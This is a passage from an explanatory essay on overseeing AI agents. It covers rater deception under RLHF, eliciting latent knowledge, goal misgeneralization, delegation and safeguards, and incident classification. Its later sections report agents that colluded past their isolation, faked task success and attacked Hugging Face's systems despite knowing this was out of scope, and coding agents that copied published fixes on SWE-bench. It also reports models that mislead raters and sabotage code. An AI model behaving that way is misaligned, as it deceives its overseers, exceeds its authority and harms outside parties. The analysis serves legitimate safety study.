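An agent that acts without asking may therefore have the right goal. The game assumes that the agent shares the human's goal, but managers can't assume this when deciding whether to let an agent act without asking. Garber and colleagues add that the payoff may leave out some of what the human wants, in which case she may not prefer the plan with the highest payoff. The guarantee about information also depends on her drawing the right conclusion when the assistant waits. If she ignores what waiting reveals, knowing more about her own computer can lower the payoff.

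### When the question is the warning

The game also assumes that asking has no downside, an assumption that later work drops. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites Garber and colleagues' result as directly relevant to overseeing more capable systems, and studies when to use limited human oversight. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, builds on that model and gives the agent private information as well.

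Tong's example is a warehouse robot about to pull an item from a high shelf at speed. Its sensors show that a bracket has partly collapsed and that the load will fall, but the operator can't see this from the floor. A safe retrieval is worth 430 to her and a hazardous one −840. She thinks 30% of such proposals are hazardous, which gives an expected value of 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49, so she would approve the retrieval if the robot asked. Asking carries a penalty of 100. The robot predicts that she would approve, so it goes ahead without asking, and the load falls.

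She and the robot want the same thing, and the robot knew about the danger. The accident happens because she treats the robot's question as routine. If both understood that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, she would take the question as a warning and stop the retrieval. The robot doesn't know how much she minds such accidents. If it thinks there is an even chance that she would want to stop a hazardous retrieval, this shared understanding is worth 0.3 × (0.5 × 840 − 100) = 96 per proposal on average.

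Without such an understanding, she might learn from accidents that this robot's proposals are dangerous. The robot could also keep asking until she takes its questions seriously. Tong shows that this can be worthwhile even if she ignores the first question, but doesn't establish the best way to combine the two. Tong also suggests keeping questions scarce so that they stay informative. If a hospital agent asks about every order, its managers will learn to click "approve" automatically.

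### Raters who see less

People may have to rate an agent's decisions for training even when they can't judge them. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse the case where the agent sees everything and its raters see only part of it. RLHF, the training method based on human ratings, then rewards the agent for how good its work looks to raters with that partial view.

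Suppose the hospital's managers rate each drug purchase from the invoice alone. They value a purchase of A at 5 and a purchase of B at 4, based on their January beliefs. An agent trained on these ratings learns to buy A whatever the safety report contains. The hospital then gets 5 per order instead of the 8.25 it would get from an agent that heeded alarms. Raters who see only what the designers knew in January will apply the specification-time standard even if nobody chose it.

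Lang and colleagues define two kinds of failure:

- *Deceptive inflation* is getting a better rating while making the raters overestimate the results by more. The agent that always buys A does this. The managers overvalue each unsafe purchase by 45, so their average overestimate is 4.5 per order, compared with 0.9 for an agent that heeds alarms. By this definition an agent can be deceptive without telling a lie.
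- *Overjustification* is giving up real value so that the raters underestimate the results by less. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who spends the whole of a weekly meeting going through last week's work. The adviser learns more about that work, but they have no time left to plan the next steps.

They prove that, if a given course of events always looks the same to raters, these are the only two ways training can favour a worse policy over a truly best one that would have got a lower rating. The favoured policy must show at least one of the two failures compared with the best one.

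An obvious remedy is to interpret ratings in light of what the raters could see. Training with this correction found the best policy in three of four simulated tests, and ordinary training found it in none. Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three successes to luck, because the ratings didn't contain enough information to identify the best policy. In their example, an agent installs software and can hide the error messages. A successful installation looks the same to raters whether or not the agent hid anything, so nobody can tell from their ratings how much they would mind the hiding.

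In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people between 3 and 10 minutes to check a language model's answers, and time was the raters' main limitation. After RLHF, the model was no better at answering questions about long texts or writing programs, but it was better at convincing people that it was right. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on the questions and 18.3% on the programs.

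In 2021, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano and his colleagues drew a general requirement from this problem in their work on eliciting latent knowledge. As Lang and colleagues summarize it, people who see only part of a situation can give accurate feedback only if they can find out what the AI system knows about the rest. An overseer needs to learn only the facts that would change the verdict. For the drug order, the only such fact is whether the report raised an alarm.

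It is hard to train the agent to report that fact honestly. Suppose the managers ask "Was there an alarm?" and reward answers that match their reading of the report. The agent can do well by saying what it found or by predicting what the managers will conclude. These methods give different answers when the managers would misread the report.

According to *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), if evaluators make mistakes during training that follow a learnable pattern, a sufficiently capable agent is certain to generalize in an undesirable way. Even if they make no mistakes in training, the agent may have learned to imitate them if they would make mistakes in some other situation and nothing in the training favours an honest agent. This result concerns feedback on answers, so managers can still open the report themselves. For some tasks, they can also wait for the results,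 as in the RLHS experiments with shoppers.

### Trusting an agent with one job or with everything

Managers who can't verify an agent's knowledge can still ask whether they would do better with the agent or without it. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Chari and colleagues (2026) base the answer on how accurate the agent's beliefs are, how closely its values match those of the person delegating, and its *reach*, meaning the choices it will face and the options it will have.

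Suppose first that the agent has the same values as Alice, the person delegating. She should let it make every possible decision for her only if she totally trusts its beliefs, a condition that Dorst and other philosophers identified in 2021:

E[X | the agent expects X to be at least *t*] ≥ *t*, for every quantity X and every number *t*

Here E is Alice's own expectation. If she learns that the agent expects a drug to be worth at least 8, she must also expect it to be worth at least 8. The same applies to anything else the agent might estimate.

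Alice needs even more if the agent's values may differ from hers. Herrmann and colleagues prove, under some technical assumptions, that she should trust the agent with every decision only if, after learning what it believes and values, she would have all the same preferences between actions as it does. This is because any disagreement, however small, could be the only thing at stake in some decision, and an agent with authority over everything might face that decision.

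A disagreement over values may never matter in a single domain. Suppose the purchasing agent shares the hospital's values except that it adds a bonus of 3 to any older drug. After an alarm it buys B. Without one it compares nearly 9 for A with 4 + 3 = 7 for B and buys A. Both purchases are right, so the hospital gets the full 8.25. If the hospital then lets the agent choose every drug, it will eventually compare a new drug worth 6 with an older one worth 4, value the older one at 7, and buy the wrong one. If the bonus were 6 instead of 3, the agent would always buy B, and the hospital would do better to buy A without it.

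Better information doesn't always make up for different values. In one of Herrmann and colleagues' examples, Alice can open a box that holds −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability. By herself she always opens it, for an average of 2. Bob can first rule out one value that isn't in the box. If he wanted what Alice wants, he would earn her 2.33 on average. But he also has a private stake in opening the box, equally likely to be a bonus of 4 or a penalty of 3. Going through the twelve equally likely cases shows that he would earn Alice only 1.92, so she should decide for herself. (The score that Herrmann and colleagues calculate for Bob omits two of the twelve cases, but including them doesn't change their verdict.)

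Alice may also do better to ask the agent for its estimate and decide for herself than to delegate to it or ignore it. Suppose she thinks rain is as likely as not. The agent will say either 60% or 40%, and she believes it is so underconfident that rain always follows a forecast of 60% and never follows one of 40%. Someone then offers her a bet that wins 10 cents if it rains and loses 90 cents if it doesn't. The agent would turn the bet down even when its forecast is 60%. Alice would do no worse by letting the agent handle her bets on rain than by ignoring it, but she would do better to ask for its forecast and take the bet herself if the answer is 60%. When an agent can state its evidence briefly, a person who knows its weaknesses can sometimes use that evidence better than the agent can.

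The options an agent has can matter as much as its accuracy. In another example, Alice and Bob have the same beliefs and values, but she has access to three boxes and he has access to five. If each box is equally likely to come up, her average is 0.67 and his is 1.9, because his two extra boxes are good. She should be willing to pay him up to about 1.23 per box to act for her. Extra options could also be bad. Suppose the hospital could instead buy A without an agent, which is worth 5 per order, and its managers fear that the agent will choose whatever is worst for them. If the agent can only choose between A and B, its worst possible result is 0.75 per order, and it is worth using if the managers are at least 57% sure that it is sound. If it could also cause a result of −1,000, they would need to be 99.7% sure.

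### How much discretion should the agent have?

People can limit an agent's influence over a job without taking the job away from it entirely. In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2025) work out how much influence to give an AI adviser that may want to help or to harm.

In their opening example, a risky treatment works for 40% of patients. Treating a patient correctly is worth 1, treating one wrongly −1, and leaving a patient untreated 0. Without advice, the best policy is to treat nobody. The designer lets the AI use an attribute that splits patients into groups of 40% and 60%, and asks it how the attribute relates to the need for treatment. In the best case, the smaller group contains exactly the patients who need treatment, the AI says so, and the average result is 0.4. In the worst case, the smaller group again contains exactly those patients, but the AI reports that nobody in it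 needs treatment and that two-thirds of the larger group do. The false report still implies that 40% of all patients need treatment, so the designer can't detect the lie from existing records. The designer treats the larger group, none of whom need it, and the average result is −0.6.

If those were the only possibilities, the designer should use the advice only if the AI had more than a 60% chance of being honest. Checking an agent's claims against established facts rules out only the lies that contradict those facts.

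The designer can, however, choose which attributes the AI may use, and so limit how many patients its advice can affect. Suppose only 25% of patients need the treatment, and the AI may use only an attribute that singles out 1% of patients. At worst, it gets that 1% treated wrongly. A larger group raises both the possible benefit and the possible harm. When fewer than a third of patients need treatment, both grow at a constant rate, so a designer who only weighs benefit against harm should give the AI either full influence or none. Partial influence makes sense for a designer who must keep the possible harm below a certain limit.

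An AI has more ways to lie when the need within a group is more evenly split, so the designer faces a worse trade-off for those groups. Fudenberg and Liang find that a designer who becomes more worried should still withdraw the AI's influence over the most lopsided groups first and the evenly split ones last.

*Friend or Foe* assumes that the AI is completely aligned or completely misaligned and that the designer decides only once. The purchasing agent that adds a bonus to older drugs is neither, and its managers place many orders. They can give it a small share of the orders at first and increase that share as they check more of its purchases.

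### What each safeguard costs

Besides limiting an agent's influence, a hospital could use four safeguards, each with its own costs:

| Safeguard | Main cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The agent tells people before it acts | Time spent reading notices | Anything the notice leaves out or people don't read |
| The agent asks when its choice departs from what they would approve | Delay and an expert's time | A bad purchase that looks normal |
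| The hospital keeps a record of the evidence | Storage, privacy, and time for later checks | It can't undo the purchase |
| The hospital limits irreversible steps | Higher prices and lost opportunities | Small losses that add up |

*Telling people first* is easy because the agent can go ahead unless someone objects. Somebody may also know something the agent doesn't, such as how patients on one ward react to B. But the notice has to include the fact that matters. A pharmacist can do little with "Buying B today", but if the agent writes "Buying B because of a safety concern in the report on A" and attaches the report, the pharmacist can check the reason in a minute. If the agent has weighed thousands of documents, a short notice may not be enough.

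*Asking about departures* takes longer, since the order has to wait for an answer. Suppose each question causes the hospital a loss of 1, and a pharmacist who reads the report always gives the right answer. A sound agent departs from the expected purchase of A in 12.5% of orders, so the average loss from asking is 0.125 per order, compared with 1 if it asked every time. If there is a 0.05 chance that the agent always prefers B, asking is worthwhile as long as the loss per question is less than about 1.26. Above that, the hospital would lose more on unnecessary questions from sound agents than it would save by correcting a misaligned one.

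This safeguard makes the agent ask only when its purchase would surprise people, so it can miss bad purchases that they expect. For example, an agent that favours the makers of new drugs buys A even after an alarm. The managers expected it to buy A, so the rule doesn't make it ask. Such orders are also the most likely to expose patients to an unsafe drug.

*A record of the evidence* covers both cases. It should show what the agent had received by the time it acted, and a system outside the agent's control should keep it. The managers needn't read all of it. Suppose they pick one order in five at random and compare the purchase with the report. An agent that always buys B is wrong by its own evidence in 87.5% of orders, so they have about an 85% chance of catching it within ten orders, which means reading two reports on average. An agent that always buys A is wrong in only 12.5% of orders,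 so catching it would take an average of 40 orders. The purchases go ahead in the meantime, so a record is better suited to frequent small decisions than to a single large one.

*Limiting irreversible steps* is the only one of the four that works even if nobody can understand the evidence. If the hospital buys a month's supply of A instead of a year's and learns within the month that A is unsafe, it loses about a twelfth as much. But it also loses discounts and does extra paperwork on every order, including the good ones. Moving every patient to a new treatment tonight, as in Demski's example, could become a trial on one ward, but some decisions, such as whether to perform an emergency operation, can't be divided this way.

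For routine drug orders, the hospital could keep records, check a random sample, and have the agent send the report with each purchase of B. It could have the agent ask the pharmacist only about orders that are both unusual and large, so that the pharmacist gets few enough questions to take each one seriously. The hospital has to decide in advance whether the agent may place orders that are large, hard to reverse and too urgent for anyone to check.

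## Which bad results are alignment failures?

Some purchases will look wrong whatever safeguards the hospital chooses, and its managers have to find the cause because the remedies differ. Retraining an agent that was unlucky may teach it to ignore alarms. If the agent's goal never included patients' welfare, giving it better data will only make it better at pursuing the goal it has.

Calling the agent "misaligned" doesn't establish what caused the bad result, because researchers use the word in several ways. Some use it to describe the agent's motive, and others its instructions, its behaviour in new situations or its conduct on one occasion. Different information is relevant to each meaning.

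### What the definitions imply about information

In 2018 Paul Christiano proposed calling an AI system aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants. Under this definition, reviewers would judge an agent by its own beliefs, even false ones. An agent that buys an unsafe drug because it misread the safety report is aligned but incompetent if it was trying to help the hospital. New information causes no difficulty for the definition, because an agent that is trying to help will use whatever it learns. But reviewers have to infer what an agent is trying to do from its behaviour, which may fit several combinations of goals and beliefs, as the two hospitals' purchases did.

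Outer alignment concerns the specification, not the agent. The hospital's blood-pressure reward stops matching the hospital's goal once the heart-damaging drug appears, even if nobody could have predicted it. What the designers knew in January matters only for deciding whether they were careless.

A system can also learn the wrong goal from a correct specification. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in an order it didn't know. During training, another player visited them in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers substituted a player that used a wrong order, the agent still moved skilfully around obstacles, but it kept following the player even though it could see the penalties it was collecting. When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which they count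 as a failure of capability and not of the goal.

They say that goal misgeneralization occurs when three things are true in a new situation:

1. The system is capable of achieving the intended goal, in the sense that people could quickly tune it to do so, compared with training a system from scratch.
2. Its behaviour doesn't achieve the intended goal.
3. Its behaviour does achieve some other goal.

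In another of their experiments, an agent gained a point for each apple it collected and lost one whenever a monster caught it. It could pick up shields for protection. One version trained in rounds of 25 steps, where monsters were nearly always present and collecting shields usually made sense. In rounds of 200 steps, it often destroyed all the monsters but kept collecting shields at the expense of apples, even though it could see the whole grid and no monsters were left. Agents trained in rounds of 100 steps had practised without monsters and didn't have this problem.

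Unlike the hospital's agent, which surprises its designers by responding to new information, the agents in the experiments carried on as they had in training, despite new information that would have changed what their designers wanted. A reviewer who only checks whether an agent does what its designers expected could miss this kind of failure.

But the definition does not separate wrong goals from stubborn beliefs. The agent described earlier thinks half of all new drugs are unsafe, so it buys B even when there is no alarm. If all its training orders had involved alarms, it would have performed perfectly in training. It could probably quickly learn to buy A, it fails to serve patients best, and its behaviour fits the goal of buying the older drug. It therefore meets all three conditions, even though it may care only about patients. Shah and colleagues deliberately do not require a system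 to have an internal representation of a goal, which makes their definition easier to apply but also makes it possible to mistake a stubborn belief for a wrong goal.

Companies that have to report incidents need a working definition of misalignment that they can apply before they understand an agent's motives. Großmann cites two, one from a framework that OpenAI published in September 2026 and one from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. On Großmann's reading, both classify unauthorized, deceptive or otherwise unintended behaviour as misalignment, whether or not it does harm.

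OpenAI promised its framework after acknowledging that it hadn't publicly disclosed that its agents had written to outside websites. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), researchers had found about 17,000 posts on a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. Posts on an abandoned wiki may do little damage, but a company that waited for damage before reporting would not disclose cases in which agents acted without permission but caused no harm.

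To apply a definition based on conduct, a reviewer needs to know what the agent was allowed to do and what it told people, but not how things turned out, and often not what the agent had learned. The definition's weak point is the phrase "otherwise unintended", which people can apply to almost any bad result unless they first settle what was intended, as Großmann argues they should.

### Four questions

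The managers can find the cause of most bad results by asking four questions in order:

1. *Did the agent have evidence that its designers lacked?* If so, the reviewer should use that evidence in answering the other questions. If not, the surprise must have another source, such as a different prior, a misread instruction or a wrong goal.
2. *Given that evidence, would the action serve the designers' goal?* This is the informed-designer test. If the answer is no, the agent may have a wrong goal, or the designers may have stated their goal badly, so that the agent did what they wrote but not what they meant. Sometimes there is no answer because the designers never decided what they wanted.
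3. *Was the evidence sound and the inference competent?* If not, the agent may have had the right goal and a wrong belief. If a forged report would have fooled any careful reader, relying on it was bad luck.
4. *Was the action within the agent's authority?* An agent can be right about what would help and still have no permission to do it.

If the answers to the last three questions are all yes and the result is still bad, the cause was bad luck. Reviewers should ask all four questions even after finding one fault, since there may be others.

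Here is how they sort the cases from the hospital:

| What the agent did | Cause | What the hospital should change |
|---|---|---|
| Bought B after an alarm that proved false | Bad luck | Nothing |
| Bought B because it mistook a 7% risk for an 80% risk | Wrong belief | How the agent reasons |
| Kept buying a drug that lowers blood pressure but damages the heart | Badly stated goal | The reward |
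| Bought the drug that helps more patients, when another would add more years of life | Unclear human wishes | Its own decision about what "best" means |
| Switched to B after an alarm without the pharmacist's required approval | Exceeded authority | The agent's permissions, and perhaps the agent |
| Bought B because it was cheaper, regardless of the report | Wrong goal | The agent |

The last row describes an alignment failure on Christiano's definition, and the first two rows do not. The blood-pressure case is an alignment failure if the agent pursues the measurement for its own sake and isn't trying to work out what the hospital wants. When wishes are unclear, we can't say that an agent went against them, though if it noticed the ambiguity and had time, it should have asked.

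The definitions disagree most about the missing approval. Under Christiano's definition, whether skipping the pharmacist was an alignment failure depends on whether the agent thought she had already agreed or knew she would refuse. Under the conduct-based definitions, the agent acted without authority in both cases. A hospital could reasonably log both as incidents but respond to them differently. An agent that wrongly thought it had permission needs clearer information about its permissions, while one that knew it lacked permission will probably ignore clearer rules too.

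*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four types of case in which leading models, acting as autonomous agents, sabotaged code, assisted fraud, mislabelled material or coached whistleblowers. The whistleblower cases show why an agent's goals and its authority should be judged separately. An agent that coaches a whistleblower may be serving the public well while working against the employer who gave it instructions.

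### When the agent buys B for a reason of its own

A purchase can get a good answer on every question even though the agent has the wrong goal. Suppose there is an alarm and the agent buys B only because B is cheaper. The agent has evidence that its designers lacked, buying B serves the patients, the report is sound, and the agent is allowed to place the order.

The four questions are about an action, but an agent's goal also determines what it would do given different evidence. To identify the goal, the managers have to change the evidence and see whether the purchase changes. If the report contains no alarm, a sound agent switches to A, while the cost-minimizing agent still buys B.

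The agent that thinks half of all new drugs are unsafe also buys B in that test, so the managers should add a second report with no alarm, independent of the first and equally reliable. The second report lowers the agent's estimate of the chance that A is unsafe from about 0.17 to about 0.04. The agent then values A at nearly 8, so it switches to A. The cost-minimizing agent won't switch however many such reports it reads.

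No amount of evidence will separate the agent that favours the makers of new drugs from the one that is certain all new drugs are safe, but the managers can tell them apart by changing the values. Suppose they tell both agents that A, even if safe, is now worth only 3. The agent that is certain A is safe will buy B, which is worth 4, while the agent that favours the makers of new drugs will still buy A if its preference is strong enough.

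Tests like these work less well on agents that recognize them. Großmann cites a 2026 experiment in which researchers trained models on texts describing how evaluations work. The models then refused harmful requests more often in safety tests, which suggests that such tests can make models look safer than they are.

### Limits that hold whatever the agent learns

The answer to the fourth question can override a good answer to the second. An agent may have excellent evidence that an action would help and still not be allowed to take it. This restriction can make sense because real agents make mistakes and act among other people, whereas Good's theorem implies only that a perfect reasoner acting alone can't gain by ignoring free evidence.

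Suppose the hospital forbids its agent to place any order above a fixed sum. In 1 order out of 1,000, breaking this limit would gain the hospital 50, and the agent recognizes every such case. But in 1 out of every 200 other orders, the agent wrongly concludes that breaking the limit would help, and each mistake loses the hospital 100. If the agent could use its own judgement, it would break the limit about six times in 1,000 orders, once correctly and five times by mistake. The hospital would gain 50 and lose about 500.

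The agent may find its evidence equally convincing on all six occasions. An agent that knew its own error rate would realise it was probably wrong and keep to the limit voluntarily. The hospital needs the limit because it can't count on the agent to do this. With these figures, the hospital would do better without the limit only if the agent made this mistake less than about once in 2,000 orders.

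There are three other reasons for such limits. If outsiders know that the right evidence will persuade an agent to break a rule, they have a reason to fabricate that evidence. Managers can also detect a breach without understanding what the agent has read, since they only have to see that a forbidden order went through. And some limits protect people who never delegated anything to the agent. The hospital has no right to enter a supplier's computers, so it can't give its agent that right, whatever the agent learns about the hospital's wishes.

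A valid objection to limits is that they sometimes forbid the better action. In the example, the hospital loses 50 in every 1,000 orders this way. The loss could be far greater if the forbidden order were for an antidote that patients needed within the hour. A poorly worded limit can also cause losses that serve no purpose. "Never buy A after an alarm" would still rule out A after the publisher had withdrawn the report as a fabrication. The chance that A is unsafe would then be back to 0.1, and A would again be the better purchase.

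Designers can reduce these losses by setting few limits, and only on actions that would be very harmful if the agent were wrong. They can also make sure the agent is always allowed to ask for help when a limit stops it from acting. An agent that can't place the order for the antidote should still be able to call the pharmacist and explain why it is urgent. If nobody answers, patients may die because of the rule. The hospital's designers accepted that possibility when they wrote the rule, so an agent that follows it hasn't failed them. They would have wanted an exception for this order had they known about it, but any rule that allowed it would also have allowed mistaken orders that the agent couldn't tell apart from it.

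A limit also has to work. The payment system mentioned earlier does, because it rejects large orders even if the agent has rationalized making an exception.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its agents on ExploitGym, a set of computer-security tasks. Each agent had to attack a target program and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, to prove it had succeeded. The instructions made clear that the agent could use only one specified weakness. According to METR, many of the tasks were impossible, and the benchmark's creators estimated the share at roughly 30–40%.

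OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. They worked together on ways to make cheating look like success. About 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An automated analysis of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour classed 97 as wanting access to the program that would score their work, or information about it.

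The four questions give the following answers:

*Evidence.* The agents did know something that their designers didn't. Many had worked out that their task was impossible.

On that evidence, the attack didn't serve the designers' goal. People run a test to find out what an agent can do. If the designers had known a task was impossible, they would have wanted the agent to say so, or at least to fail. A faked success would have given them a false result for a task that should have been thrown out.

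The agents correctly believed that the tasks were impossible, but they were wrong about the scoring. Within hours they had found a way to calculate the flags, but they thought the scorer would read the record of their work and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so they could have passed by submitting the calculated flags. This mistake helps explain why they attacked another company. Correcting it might have prevented the attack, but they would still have cheated.

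The agents had no permission to exploit external infrastructure, and at least some of them knew it. One noted that the user had authorized only the target server. Another wrote that “external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope”. It then added that the task was impossible and that its peers were taking part, and decided to continue.

New information therefore doesn't excuse the agents here. Learning that the task was impossible gave them a reason to stop or report the problem, but it didn't change whether they were allowed to enter Hugging Face's computers. One agent that came across the attack recognized it as malicious and decided not to take part. METR scanned for agents that considered alerting humans and found only three to six, none of which did so.

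The agents received assignments from one another, and an OpenAI researcher said that their training had taught them to collaborate in certain cases. This may explain why so many joined in, but it isn't a defence, because other agents couldn't give them permission that OpenAI itself didn't have.

The agents' exact goal is harder to identify. Most of their behaviour suggests that they wanted a passing score however they could get it. Yet some risked or gave up their own chance of passing to gather information for the others, which doesn't fit an agent that cares only about its own score. The origin of the goal is also unclear. OpenAI may have rewarded passing in a way that favoured cheating, which would make this partly a case of a badly stated goal, or the agents may have learned the wrong lesson from sound rewards. The investigation didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training. The Decoder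 reports that METR wants independent investigations of such incidents to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour.

The investigators found that agents often knew they were doing something unintended, but they based this on scans of only 10 to 30 transcripts. They also relied heavily on AI agents to read the material, and these reviewers sometimes sided with the agents they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code with a harmless-looking description. An AI reviewer suggested that this might be less worrying than it seemed, because other agents had approved it and, for all the agent knew, the owner might have too. An unsupported guess about what an agent might have believed can excuse almost anything, so a reviewer should look for evidence in the record that the agent did believe it.

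The verdict could be different for an agent that misunderstood where its task ended. Anthropic has published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, three of which it found in records of security tests. A model that mistakes a real company's server for part of a test has a wrong belief about what it is allowed to access. If it realises the mistake and carries on, it has the same fault as the agents at Hugging Face.

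### Bug fixes from after the task's date

In another case, the agents' information did help with the task, and the question is whether they were allowed to use it. SWE-bench tests coding agents on real bugs from public software projects. For each task, the agent gets a copy of a project from before its developers fixed a bug and has to write a fix. In September 2025, people reported that some agents had looked through later versions of the project, which contained the developers' fix.

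Removing the later versions from the agent's copy doesn't entirely solve the problem, because the projects are public. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, by Poolside, a company that develops coding models, shows an agent trying to download a project's history from GitHub and search it for changes related to its task. The command failed, but an agent with internet access can try again.

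The later versions date from after the moment at which the task is set, but like the hospital's safety report, they existed before the agent acted, so their date alone is no reason to ignore them. A programmer who has to fix a bug at work should check whether somebody has already fixed it, because a two-minute search could save their employer a day's wages. The people running SWE-bench, however, want to know whether the agent can write the fix itself, so a copied answer is useless to them.

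Whether it is an alignment failure depends on what the testers told the agent and what it understood:

- If they told it not to look up the answer, it exceeded its authority.
- If they only told it to fix the bug and gave it the project's full history, they stated their goal badly, and using the history was a natural way to do what they asked.
- If they didn't mention the history but the agent realised that this was a test and that copying would spoil it, it knowingly acted against their goal without breaking an explicit rule. This is closer to the Hugging Face case, though far less serious.

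A score can't distinguish between these. Suppose an agent can fix 50 out of 100 bugs by itself and finds published answers to another 20. It will score 70, but if a company buys it to work on private code, it will fix only about half of the bugs. The score misleads the company whether or not the agent did anything wrong.

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, prevents agents from copying existing fixes during tests by deleting the project's history before the agent starts and restoring it only for scoring. It also blocks internet access by default, except to approved sources of software packages. Cursor says these restrictions are specific to tests built from old public projects. It prefers tests based on private code, where agents can use their tools as they would in real work. An agent that learned never to look for an existing fix would be worse at the work the test is supposed to measure.

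An agent that isn't sure whether it is doing a job for an employer or being tested can submit the fix and say where it found it. An employer would be satisfied, and a tester would know to discard the result.
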